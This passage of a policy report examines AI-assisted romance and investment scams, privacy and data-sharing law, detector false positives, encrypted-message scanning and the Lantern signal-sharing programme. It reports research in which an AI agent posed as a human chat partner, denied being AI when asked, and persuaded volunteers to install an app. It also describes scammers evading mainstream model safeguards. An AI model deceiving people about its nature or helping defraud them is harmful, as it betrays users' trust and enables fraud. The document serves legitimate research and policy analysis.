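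The definition of catastrophic risk in California's law includes a model committing theft by false pretences, or obtaining property by lying, which is very like fraud. But the model must act without meaningful human oversight, and a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Date Bait had human staff and supervisors at every stage. At an illustrative $3,000 a day, it would have taken about $1.1 million a year, far below the damage threshold.

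The Tumbler Ridge shooting would not have met California's threshold either, because eight people died and a person held the gun. These laws mainly cover disasters, and most of their reporting requirements apply only after harm has happened. OpenAI had no such incident to report when it banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025. A developer that found a scammer's list of targets before any of them had paid would also have no incident to report. The Frontier Model Forum accepts mandatory incident reports if they are precisely defined, but this position therefore commits its members to very little on fraud.

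Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on advanced AI by early December 2026, and none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford say the proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Such a regulator would mostly assess what a model can do, but Date Bait needed only flattery, translation and tidy paperwork, which any commercial model can produce.

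## The view that sharing must be limited to protect users

A duty to report misuse would send information about AI users, including people who had done nothing wrong, to more companies and more officials. Privacy and civil liberties groups want strict limits on what companies may share and with whom. They worry most about what happens after a company shares its suspicion of a user, because the user rarely finds out and cannot easily correct a mistake.

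### What people tell a chatbot

People tell chatbots things they might not tell a friend. *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, the law firm Perkins Coie's account of a 2026 conference panel, mentions medical problems, philosophical views and romantic questions. The panellists thought these conversations were arguably more sensitive than a phone's location history. US police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of that history from a phone company. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, adds that a chatbot becomes more useful as it remembers more, so the company's record of the user's life grows too.

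These records can also contain scam victims' secrets. Because the Date Bait scammers used ChatGPT, OpenAI had sexually explicit conversations and reports identifying the men they were defrauding. If OpenAI had sent a victim's bank the whole record, the bank would have learned about its customer's sex life, though it needed only the number of the account collecting the money. The best reply to this objection is that sharing only a short signal, such as an account number, exposes much less, but this does not help a person whom the company has wrongly suspected.

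### Losing several accounts at once

A wrong suspicion can do serious damage even when only one company acts on it. The New York Times reported in 2022 that a San Francisco father had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and the company closed his account, so he lost his email, photos and phone number. The police found no crime, but Google would not restore the account.

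Signal sharing could spread a mistake like this to a dating app, a messenger and a bank. Each might close the man's account with a short notice that he had broken its rules. If he complained to the bank, its staff would not have seen the evidence. BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment* warned that users might get no explanation, appeal or remedy under Lantern, a programme through which technology companies share signals of child sexual exploitation.

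Britain has long experience of the problem in banking. Cifas, a non-profit body, runs a fraud database that banks and other firms share. A fraud marker can stay there for six years, and people who have one often struggle to open a bank account. Cifas expects firms to have evidence good enough to take to the police before they add a marker. Someone who objects can see the entry, complain to the firm and then go to the Financial Ombudsman, who can tell the firm to remove it. These remedies help only people who discover the marker, and many find out when a bank turns them away.

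Those who run sharing programmes reply that a signal is not proof of wrongdoing. The Tech Coalition, the industry group behind Lantern, describes its signals as clues for further investigation and leaves each company to review them under its own rules. Block, which owns Cash App, says in *Scaling solutions for child safety online* (2026) that financial firms can share information with the police and with one another in certain situations, but have few ways to share it with other kinds of company. On this argument, too little sharing also leads to bad decisions, because a bank that knows nothing about the conversation behind a payment has to guess.

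### How an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the people it marks

How a company uses a signal matters a great deal, because even an accurate detector can mark mostly innocent people when honest users heavily outnumber scammers. Suppose an AI developer has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to scammers. Its detector catches 99% of the scammers and wrongly marks 0.1% of everyone else. It would mark 990 scammers and 9,999 innocent people, so only 9% of its marks would be right.

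If the developer sent all 10,989 names to three other companies, and each closed the accounts without checking, an innocent person who used all four services would lose four accounts. This could happen to up to 9,999 people.

Suppose a second company checks the marked accounts with an independent test that catches 90% of scammers and wrongly marks 1% of innocent people. About 891 scammers and 100 innocent people remain marked, so 90% of the marks are right. The second test is much worse than the first. If the second company ran it alone on all 10 million accounts, it would mark about 100,000 innocent people, and less than 1% of its marks would be right. It is useful only because it checks for something different in a group that the first test has already narrowed down.

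These results depend on the two tests making unrelated mistakes:

| What happens to the marked accounts | Scammers still marked | Innocent people still marked | Marks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks them | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
| Second test is independent and errs on 1% of the innocent people | 891 | 100 | 90% |
| Second test tends to make the same mistakes and errs on 30% of them | 891 | 3,000 | 23% |
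| Second company simply accepts the first company's marks | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |

The third row is realistic. A nurse working in London might use a chatbot to translate affectionate messages to a partner abroad, and send money home every month. An AI developer's software might mistake the messages for romance-scam scripts, and a bank's might flag the payments as typical of a scam. Both mistakes would happen because the nurse lives far from family. Two AI developers with similar text classifiers would probably share even more mistakes, so a payment company can usually corroborate a developer's suspicion better than another developer can.

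The situation in the last row can arise by accident. If a bank flags a customer because an AI developer sent a warning, and the developer then treats the bank's flag as confirmation, two companies appear to agree although only one of them has any evidence. A shared database can prevent this by recording who first raised the suspicion and on what grounds.

The example supports both sharing and limits on it. If the law forbade companies to compare suspicions at all, the developer would have only its own marks, 91% of which are wrong. But even in a careful check, the second company learns that the first suspected 9,999 innocent people, so it should delete the names it clears.

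Real signals can be much better than the raw marks in the example. OpenAI's investigators read the Date Bait scammers' own daily reports, so they were very unlikely to be wrong about those accounts. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that works against online child abuse, argues that radar guns and airport scanners also make errors, and that people keep using them but add procedures to protect the innocent. It says critics predicted years ago that PhotoDNA, software that matches images of known abuse, would produce a flood of false positives, and that this never happened. However, procedures sometimes fail. Amazon's mistaken reports to NCMEC concerned training data, so no customer lost an account, but the same practice applied to users would have done serious harm.

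### How private sharing can become a route to the police

Information that one company gives another can end up with the government. As the next part explains, US law probably stops an AI developer from volunteering a customer's account records to the police in most cases, but lets it give them to a private company. A bank that receives them may have to file a suspicious activity report, which investigators can read without a warrant or the customer's knowledge. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, has a similar worry about academic research. In *New CDT Report on Independent Researchers' Access to Data*, Thakur warns that gaps in US law may let police obtain social media data from researchers.

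Police already use chatbot conversations as evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* describes an arson prosecution connected with California's Palisades Fire, in which the government cited the defendant's exchanges with ChatGPT about fire. Pfefferkorn is more concerned about "reverse" warrants, in which police start with a prompt instead of a suspect and ask the company who typed it. Investigators used this method on OpenAI in 2025 to find one user. A company that can do that can probably also list everyone who typed something similar.

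The history of a similar tool, the "geofence" warrant for data on who was near a place at a certain time, suggests how quickly such requests can grow. These warrants came to make up more than a quarter of the US warrants Google received, and Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them. OpenAI's policy is to hand over users' content only under a valid warrant or its equivalent, while xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas, which are easier to obtain.

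The US Constitution also makes it risky to force companies to search their users' data. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government and those acting on its behalf, but not searches a company makes for its own reasons. If Congress ordered AI developers to search every chat for fraud, an accused scammer could argue that the developer had acted as the government's agent and ask the court to exclude the evidence. This is one reason US child protection law does not require companies to look for abuse. Rules requiring banks to monitor payments do not face the same obstacle, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that customers have no Fourth Amendment protection in their bank's records.

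### What US law lets an AI developer disclose

The main US statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which separates the contents of a communication from records about the customer. The text published by FindLaw bans a covered service from knowingly disclosing contents to anyone, with a list of exceptions. It allows the service to give account records to "any person other than a governmental entity". If the Act covers ChatGPT, the rules for Date Bait would have looked like this:

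| What OpenAI held | Could it volunteer this to Telegram or a bank? | Could it volunteer this to US police? |
|---|---|---|
| Account records, such as the scammer's registered email address and IP address | Yes | Only with consent, in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, or where necessary to run its service or protect its own rights or property |
| Contents, such as prompts, translations and reports on victims | Only with consent, or where necessary to run its service or protect its own rights or property | In the same cases as for records, and also if it came across the contents inadvertently and they appear to concern a crime |

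The Act has an exception for child abuse reports to NCMEC but none for fraud. Contents include any information about the substance of a communication, so a Telegram username or bank account number that a scammer typed into a prompt is probably contents, while the email address the scammer registered with is a record. The Act therefore places its tightest restrictions on the information that would help a bank most. The scammers' location abroad would not exempt OpenAI from these restrictions, since a federal appeals court held in *Suzlon v. Microsoft* (2011) that the Act also protects foreigners who use a US email service.

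An AI developer that wanted to warn a bank about a scammer would have to fit the warning into one of the exceptions. It could write permission to share into its terms of use and argue that the scammer had consented, although courts do not always accept consent buried in long terms. It could also argue that it was protecting its own service from criminals, but a critic would reply that the warning protects the bank's customers, whereas the exception covers only the provider's own interests. Even telling a victim only that someone is using ChatGPT to defraud him arguably reveals the substance of the scammer's chats.

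Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers chatbots. Congress wrote it for services that carry messages between people or store and process data for customers. Pfefferkorn argues that courts have treated the exchange between a web browser and a website as a communication for more than 20 years, even though no human is on the other end, and that prompts and replies are no different. The government's 2025 warrant application to OpenAI cited the Act, though Pfefferkorn concedes that an agent may have copied standard wording. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* also counts OpenAI among the companies bound by US communications privacy law. The Perkins Coie panel agreed that the Act probably applies to many chatbots, but warned that a court could decide otherwise because the Act's definitions are outdated.

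A California case also raises doubt about whether the Act covers AI developers. Adrian Pina, who was awaiting trial for his brother's murder, sought the brother's social media messages from Meta and Snap for his defence. The companies refused, citing the Act. In the 2024 opinion published by California Courts, an appeal court held that the Act did not restrict them, because they could access and use their customers' information for their own business purposes. By the same reasoning, the Act might not cover an AI developer that trains its models on users' chats.

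The digital rights group EFF (2024), writing with CDT, told California's Supreme Court that the ruling broke with nearly 40 years of precedent. EFF warned that it would let Meta, Snap and similar companies voluntarily give the contents of users' messages to any other corporation. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, adds that the ruling affects other parts of the Act, including the rules on how police can compel disclosure. A developer outside the Act could much more easily warn a victim's bank, but it could also sell or give away everyone else's conversations just as easily.

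### What European law allows

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whether a company may share information about a person depends mainly on its purpose. The regulation covers any information about an identifiable person, so it generally applies to usernames, IP addresses and bank account numbers, even if they belong to a scammer. A company needs one of six legal grounds to share them, and for fraud signals it usually relies on "legitimate interests". The company must have a genuine purpose, the sharing must be necessary for it, and the person's own interests must not outweigh it. The GDPR's preamble recognises fraud prevention as such a purpose if the company does only what is strictly necessary.

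Other parts of the GDPR restrict how companies share data. A company that receives someone's data from another source must normally tell that person within a month, unless doing so would seriously impair the purpose of using the data. Information about health or sex life needs an extra justification, so it would be difficult to pass on the conversations of Date Bait's victims. Private companies may handle data about criminal offences only under official control or where a law authorises it. Lawyers disagree about whether a company's suspicion that someone is a scammer counts as data about an offence.

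The GDPR also restricts purely automated decisions that seriously affect a person, and this rule can apply to the company that sends a signal. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores for lenders, was itself making an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on its score. An AI developer that sent banks an automated fraud score could be in the same position, even if the banks decided whether to close accounts.

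The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company doesn't have to weigh the individual's interests when it needs to use their data to detect, investigate or prevent crime. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 protects banks and some other regulated firms from claims for breach of confidence when they share customer information to fight economic crime. It doesn't protect AI developers or contact platforms. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, told organisations in 2024 that the law does not prevent them from sharing personal information responsibly to tackle scams, so some of the reluctance to share may come from caution rather than the law.

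Messengers face a stricter rule in the EU because a separate directive protects the confidentiality of communications. The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026) creates an exception that lets messaging and webmail services voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse. The exception does not cover fraud, so Telegram could not rely on it to search ordinary chats for romance scams. A chatbot probably falls outside the directive because its conversations are not between people.

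The exception includes many of the protections that privacy groups want from any sharing scheme. A human must confirm newly found material before a company reports it. The company must tell users whose accounts it blocks how to complain to the company, the regulator and a court. It must delete the data within 12 months and publish its rate of false positives every year. It must also name the organisations it has shared data with.

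### When a shared blocklist becomes a boycott

Competition law forbids agreements between companies that restrict competition, under the Sherman Act in the US, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union in the EU, and a similar rule in the UK. Rivals that exchange plans for prices or customers can easily break these laws, but a competitor learns almost nothing useful from a list of scam websites. The US competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information on cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. They were writing about technical threats, so it is less certain that the same applies to sharing lists of suspicious customers.

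In *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), the EU's highest court held that a Spanish register through which lenders shared borrowers' credit records did not in principle restrict competition if the market was not highly concentrated, lenders could not identify one another from the data, and every lender could join on equal terms. AI developers would have trouble meeting the first condition because only a few companies make the most capable models.

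Companies take a greater legal risk if they agree to turn away the same customers. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to refuse every reseller that one of them had banned, a reseller could call this a boycott and claim that the companies wanted to control the price of access. They would have a much better defence if each received the signal, looked at its own evidence and decided for itself. The false-positive example is another reason to decide separately.

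### Proposals to scan encrypted messages

Governments have proposed searching encrypted messages mainly to find child abuse, but the same technique could be used to find scams. In client-side scanning, software on the user's phone examines a message before the app encrypts it, or after the app decrypts it, and reports a match. The encryption still protects the message between the phones, but someone outside the conversation can learn what the message contained.

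The European Commission included this kind of scanning in its 2022 proposal for a law against child sexual abuse, which critics call "Chat Control". Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports that the European Parliament rejected it, as did the member states after years of negotiation. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, require companies to use approved technology against child abuse, even in private messages. Ministers said Ofcom would not do so until it was technically feasible.

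Opponents say the scanning defeats the purpose of encryption. *'Danger to Democracy'*, by Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigned against the proposal, quotes a 2025 letter in which more than 500 scientists argued that detection on the device undermines end-to-end encryption however a company builds it. Once the software is on every phone, a government could also order the company to scan for something else.

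Critics also object to the risk of errors. The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026) reports that 594 scientists had signed a new letter by 1 December. They warned that an error rate of a few percentage points would expose millions of people's information, that organisations such as NCMEC might then receive private material, and that attackers could trigger false matches against innocent users. The scientists supported searching the messages of suspects whom a judicial authority had identified.

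That restriction would make the invented detector's marks far more reliable. Suppose the police or the company already had good reason to examine 10,000 accounts, and 1,000 of them belonged to scammers. The detector would mark 990 scammers and 9 innocent people, so 99% of its marks would be right, compared with 9% when it searched all 10 million accounts.

Supporters of scanning dispute the scientists' numbers. When an earlier letter predicted that scanning a single app would produce millions of errors a day, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection asked how its signatories could know, since they also said nobody had openly tested the technology. If an app carries 3 billion messages a day and the scanner errs on 0.1% of them, it makes 3 million errors. The dispute is about the error rate. Software that looks for copies of known images can do much better than 0.1%, while software that judges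 new images or the meaning of a conversation may do worse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, has defended matching against known images as effective and respectful of privacy.

By 1 December 2026, EU negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted messages from voluntary scanning but were still arguing about unencrypted ones, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). At least nine governments wanted companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. Parliament's negotiators wanted searches only for known material, aimed at particular users and approved in advance. The next talks were due on 8 December. If they fail, the temporary exception, which already leaves out encrypted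 messages, lasts until 3 April 2028.

An earlier version of that exception lapsed in April 2026. Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue to voluntarily* reported that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat would keep scanning. Internet Watch Foundation's *Joint statement calling for a durable legal framework to protect children* (2026) argued that voluntary detection is not secure without a lasting law. The four companies' decision shows that legal uncertainty does not always stop a company from acting. But the Commission told negotiators that this uncertainty keeps some other services from searching throughout the EU.

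Scanning would probably do less against scams than against known abuse images. A romance scammer's flattery is new each time, particularly if an AI model writes it, so a scanner would have to classify conversations by their meaning, as it does with grooming. The critics' argument about errors is strongest for this kind of scanning. A scanner could more reliably recognise the address of a known fake investment site, but scammers can register another one.

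Scam detection can also run on a user's phone without reporting anyone. Google's Messages app for Android can analyse conversations on the device and warn the user about a likely scam, without sending the conversation to Google. If the app is wrong, an honest person faces an awkward moment but doesn't lose accounts on several platforms. However, only the victim sees the warning, and they may already trust the scammer enough to ignore it.

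## How much an AI model adds to the harm

Proposals to make AI developers pay, report or share information assume that their models add substantially to scam losses. If scammers would take almost as much money without AI, a heavy duty on developers would protect few people. But if AI greatly increases what scammers take, there is little reason to exempt developers from duties placed on banks and social networks.

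The harm AI adds to a scam is the difference between what scammers take with it and what they would have taken without it. Nobody can observe the second amount, so researchers compare AI with a substitute, and the result depends on which one they choose. A model that looks powerful compared with a clumsy mass email can look mediocre compared with a person who has spent ten minutes studying the victim.

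### OpenAI's view that reach matters more than text

OpenAI judged in February 2026 that how a scam is distributed plays a significant part in its success, however much the scammers use AI. It also pointed to covert influence operations, in which some AI-written social media posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none. The difference seemed to depend more on the popularity of the accounts that published the posts than on the text.

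This is plausible, since a message has to reach people to defraud them. But every post in that comparison came from AI, so it shows that AI text does not guarantee an audience, but not how well the same accounts would have done with human writers. OpenAI admitted that its fragmentary evidence made scams hard to compare, and it has an interest in concluding that its product was not decisive.

OpenAI also found scammers using ChatGPT mostly for routine language work. In a case it named "False Witness", scammers probably based in Cambodia posed as American lawyers who could recover money that people had already lost to other scams. They invented at least six law firms and had ChatGPT make a fake New York bar membership card, but they most often asked it to translate messages to and from victims, sometimes into "American English" or the style of a lawyer. These scammers needed translation far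 more than Date Bait's Indonesian-speaking workers did, and might not have been able to run the scam at all without good English.

### What scam workers say they use AI for

The best evidence from inside the scam industry supports OpenAI's description of the tasks. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 people who had worked in romance scams that lead to fake investments. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 held more senior roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist.

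All 34 people the researchers interviewed from late 2024, when they began asking about AI, reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to polish drafts, translate into languages such as Arabic and Portuguese, and write replies to messages they pasted in from victims. Some groups were testing AI-written greetings, or having one worker run several AI-assisted conversations at once.

None of the insiders described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than API access. The groups also left the final demand for money to senior staff, who could improvise when a victim resisted.

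By contrast, criminals seem to discuss AI rarely online. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, searched 373,024 posts and comments from nine fraud and hacking communities on Dread, a darknet forum. Only 1,102 (0.30%) mentioned AI, and 62% of those were in the hacking community. The communities devoted to banks and money laundering had eight mentions between them. However, monthly mentions rose about twentyfold after ChatGPT's release.

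The forum data are only weak evidence that scammers rarely use AI, because people do not necessarily discuss the tools they use every day. A worker who pastes a message into ChatGPT for translation has little reason to mention it on Dread. The forum is also in English, and much of its traffic concerns stolen cards and hacking. The eight mentions fit the insiders' account in one respect, which is that AI seems to have changed the last step, getting the money out, much less than the conversation with the victim.

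### A blind trial of AI and human partners

Most of the labour goes into conversation. Gressel and colleagues found that in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of staff worked on making contact and building trust. They then tested whether a model could build trust by itself.

Researchers recruited volunteers for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each, and did not know that one partner was an AI agent. The agent ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with support from OpenAI's GPT-4o. It split long replies into short bursts, added typing errors and delays, and sent a friendly message if the volunteer went quiet. Both partners followed a plan drawn from scammers' playbooks but kept the relationship platonic. On the last day,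 each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

The AI partner persuaded 46% of the volunteers, while the human partner persuaded 18%. Volunteers also gave the AI higher trust scores and sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. One volunteer asked the AI partner whether it was using AI to answer, and believed it when it said it was typing between work projects.

These percentages come from only 22 people, of whom about ten obeyed the AI and four obeyed the human. Each volunteer dealt with both partners, so the answers are paired. On an exact test for paired answers, the gap passes the usual 5% threshold only if all four people who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI. The evidence for a difference in overall trust is stronger, with a 0.7% probability that chance alone would produce a gap that large.

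The comparison was also uneven. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, whereas a real scammer may have months of practice and face violence for missing a quota. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, so some volunteers may have preferred one app. Volunteers were told to chat every day, so the trial could not measure how many strangers would have ignored the AI's first message. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending savings to a stranger.

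Gressel and colleagues expected university volunteers to be harder to fool than typical victims, so they thought the danger to others might be greater. The trial cannot settle that, but it does show that a 2025 model could hold a stranger's trust for a week at least as well as a briefly trained person could. Most of a scam compound's staff do this work.

### Cheaper personal emails and convincing voices

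Experiments with phishing, in which an email tricks people into clicking a harmful link or revealing a password, help separate the quality of AI text from its price. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent test emails to about 7,700 people during a university's security training. Their software searched the web for each person's email address, summarised the results and used the summary to write a personalised message.

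| Type of email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic, whether a person or a model wrote it | 3.9% |
| Personalised by a model | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 24.2% |

AI did not increase clicks on generic emails. Personalising each email with AI more than doubled the clicks, but a person doing the same job got more than twice as many again. The AI was cheaper, at about $0.03 an email. If a worker who costs $3 an hour takes ten minutes to research and write an email, each one costs $0.50. Getting 100 clicks would then take about 413 human-written emails costing $207, or 1,000 AI emails costing $30, so a scammer who can find enough addresses would choose AI.

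A smaller experiment, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), divided 101 people into four groups. Personalised emails written by human experts and fully automated emails each had a 54% click rate, against 12% for the control group. With about 25 people in each group, one extra click moves the rate by four points, so the experiment could have missed a real difference between the two kinds of email. In both experiments, recipients lost nothing by clicking, whereas a romance scam needs weeks of persuasion after the first click.

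Voices are a separate concern because a scam call leaves little time to think. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 listeners 16 short scam calls, half with AI voices and half with people reading the same scripts. The listeners correctly identified whether a voice was AI or human 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Most mistook six of the eight AI recordings for human and five of the eight human recordings for AI.

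The human readers may have sounded unnatural because their scripts included every "um" and pause. The AI voices were standard commercial ones, not copies of someone the listener knew, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would respond to a cloned voice of a daughter in trouble. It also did not test whether anyone would have paid. A scammer who already has fluent callers gains less from a voice model than one who has none.

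### What official counts record

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports of online crime from the public, counted AI as a category for the first time in 2025. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives these totals, from which the shares follow:

| | All complaints | Complaints that refer to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
| Total losses | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
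| Investment fraud losses | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Romance and similar fraud losses | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |

Britain's figures are smaller but rising fast. According to the City of London Police (2026), victims identified AI as a factor in 956 reports to the national service, Report Fraud, in 2025–26, up 395% from 193 the year before. The linked losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Victims lost far more, £879.8 million, to investment fraud alone in 2025, according to the City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026).

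These counts include only the AI use that victims noticed, and AI works best when it goes undetected. A man who thinks he is talking to a receptionist on Telegram will not report a chatbot. The FBI drew the same conclusion from the gap between AI-linked and total investment losses. Every recent insider interviewed described daily use of ChatGPT, yet only 626 of the 23,159 romance complaints mentioned AI.

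The FBI's category can also include too much. It covers any complaint that mentions AI, so it could count a victim of a fake fund that promised to invest in AI companies, even if the scammers used no AI themselves. In Britain, part of the fivefold rise may come from victims who have learned to suspect AI. Britain also replaced its reporting service, Action Fraud, in December 2025, during the period of the count.

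Other totals overstate the harm by attributing nearly all scam losses to AI. The OECD's *AI-Enabled Scams Cause Surge in UK Financial Fraud Losses* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, attributes more than £576 million of British losses in 2025 to AI, 60 times the police figure. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* (2026) gives more than half a billion pounds as the total for all authorised payment scams that year. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, told the paper that AI had lowered the barrier to entry for criminals, but that explains only some of the losses.

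Even a perfect count of scams that used AI would not measure how much AI added to the losses. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025, and the FBI attributes these scams largely to organised groups in Southeast Asia. If AI was used in every one of them, its contribution would still depend on how much it raised the scammers' takings, which nobody has the data to determine. An increase of 10% would mean that AI added about $650 million, an increase of half would mean $2.4 billion, and the effect that the app trial found would mean $4.4 billion.

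### Where a banned scammer can go

A single AI developer can take away only the help that a scammer cannot get elsewhere. The phishing experiment is the clearest evidence that alternatives work. Czybik and colleagues used only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, so no company can watch the conversations or close the account. They chose ordinary versions of models such as Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral and avoided elaborate prompting. The 10.0% click rate is therefore roughly what a scammer could achieve without dealing with any AI developer.

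OpenAI saw a similar case outside fraud, in which a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister and the model refused. The user's later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead anyway, and described the use of locally run models, especially Chinese ones. A state operation with hundreds of staff can switch models more easily than a small gang, but some scam compounds also employ AI specialists, and software such as CloudSeven already connects to many providers.

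Still, scammers prefer some models to others. Of the 34 recent scam insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed, 30 described instructions to reach ChatGPT through a VPN, a service that hides a user's location. Their managers also told them to avoid Chinese models, for fear of government surveillance. Scammers who take this trouble to use a monitored service presumably find it better or easier to use than the alternatives.

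*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of AI in cybercrime communities, found very little successful adoption of models that criminals build for themselves. An earlier analysis of 160 forum threads had similar results, and the users in those threads mostly tried to get around the safeguards of mainstream tools.

A scam group that loses its AI can also go back to human labour, which the insiders said was cheaper. If so, stricter safeguards might return some of the writing to trafficked workers instead of ending it. This limits what a ban can achieve, though it doesn't justify leaving the accounts open.

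### What this means for a duty on one developer

The harm a ban prevents depends on what alternatives the banned group has. In an invented example, a group takes $3,000 a day from victims with the best AI model and $2,500 a day without AI. If one developer bans the group, and it works without AI for a week while moving to an equally good rival, the ban prevents $3,500 of losses. If every commercial developer kept the group out, but an open-weight model let it take $2,900 a day, the bans would prevent $100 a day, or $36,500 a year. That is about ten times what the single ban prevents, but the group would still take $400 a day more than it could without AI.

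The value of a warning, by contrast, does not depend on how much the model contributed to the harm. OpenAI's record of Date Bait's victims would have been just as useful to the victims' banks if ChatGPT had only tidied the spreadsheet. The banks could have stopped even payments that the scammers had obtained without AI's help. Evidence that AI adds little therefore weakens the case for making developers bear victims' losses much more than it weakens the case for making them share what they know.

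Scammers might still respond to a reporting duty by moving to models that nobody monitors. The insiders' attachment to ChatGPT suggests that many would stay for now, but that could change as open-weight models become easier to run.

A duty to catch scams by reading messages one at a time would also fail for the kind of scam that uses AI most. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 invented romance-scam conversations, each a week long, through three companies' standard content filters. None of the filters correctly identified a romance scam, although one of them, Meta's Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6% of a comparison set of tax scams. The filters flagged only innocent remarks, including a joke about the other person's awkwardness that one classified as harassment. Paperwork like Date Bait's daily reports gives a developer a better chance of finding such a scam, but the developer would no longer see that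 paperwork if the group moved to its own model.

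## What signal sharing has achieved against child sexual exploitation

A warning from an AI developer is useful only if other companies can receive it and act on it. Technology companies have the most experience of this in child protection. In August 2023 the Tech Coalition, an alliance of about 60 technology companies, launched Lantern, the most developed system for sharing signals between platforms. The Coalition publishes enough figures to reveal some of Lantern's weaknesses.

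### How a signal passes through Lantern

A company has to apply to join Lantern. According to BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights that assessed Lantern before its launch, an applicant must have public rules for users, a way to report child abuse, and a process for telling users about penalties and hearing their appeals. The Coalition checks the application, shows it to existing participants and then invites the company in. Since 2024 applicants have also had to confirm that they have enough staff to review signals by hand. Only technology companies and financial institutions can join, so the police, governments, charities and researchers are excluded.

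All participants sign the same legal agreement, which sets the terms for sharing. The Coalition administers it, trains the participants' staff every year and can expel a company that breaks the rules. One of the 26 companies enrolled in 2024 could not meet the compliance requirements and had to leave.

Suppose a social network finds an account that sells abuse material. It removes the account under its rules and reports the crime to the authorities (NCMEC in the United States). An employee checks the evidence and uploads a signal to ThreatExchange, an information-sharing system that Meta built and hosts for free. The signal may be a username, email address, web address, keyword or hash. A hash is a fingerprint computed from a file, which lets another company recognise a copy without receiving the file. The law and the company's published terms must allow the sharing, and the information must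 be necessary and proportionate. Participants may not upload passport numbers or sensitive personal characteristics.

A company that shares a signal must attach at least one tag from a shared list. One tag marks sextortion, in which an offender threatens to publish intimate material unless the victim pays or sends more. Optional tags can name another platform where the offender is active, or give the number of the NCMEC report so that recipients know the authorities already have the case. Since 2024, companies have also been able to send a signal only to chosen partners.

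Each recipient decides which signals to look up on its own service. It must find a breach of its own rules before it acts, and Lantern never closes an account automatically. The recipient can then report what it did and upload anything new it found. The requirement to find a breach first stops one company's mistake from spreading only if every recipient follows it, and BSR warned in 2023 that some participants might act on signals without checking them.

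Signals expire after a period that varies by type. A company must also delete a signal it shared if it decides that the signal doesn't belong in Lantern, and other participants cannot delete it. After a deletion, the Coalition keeps only the signal's type and the date of removal. Companies deleted 44,210 signals in 2025, of which 453 were account information. That total includes both expired signals and signals that companies reconsidered, so it doesn't show how many were wrong. The Coalition publishes no false positive rate, although the EU requires one from services that scan messages for abuse under its temporary exception.

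### Why signals rose while action against accounts fell

The main results come from the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* and *Lantern transparency report 2025*. The last three rows count only recipients' actions, which are in addition to any taken by the company that shared the signal.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies enrolled | 26 | 31 |
| Companies whose outcomes the Coalition counted | 10 | 26 |
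| Signals shared | 296,336 | 983,602 |
| of which web addresses | 141,923 | 574,702 |
| of which hashes | 101,285 | 369,230 |
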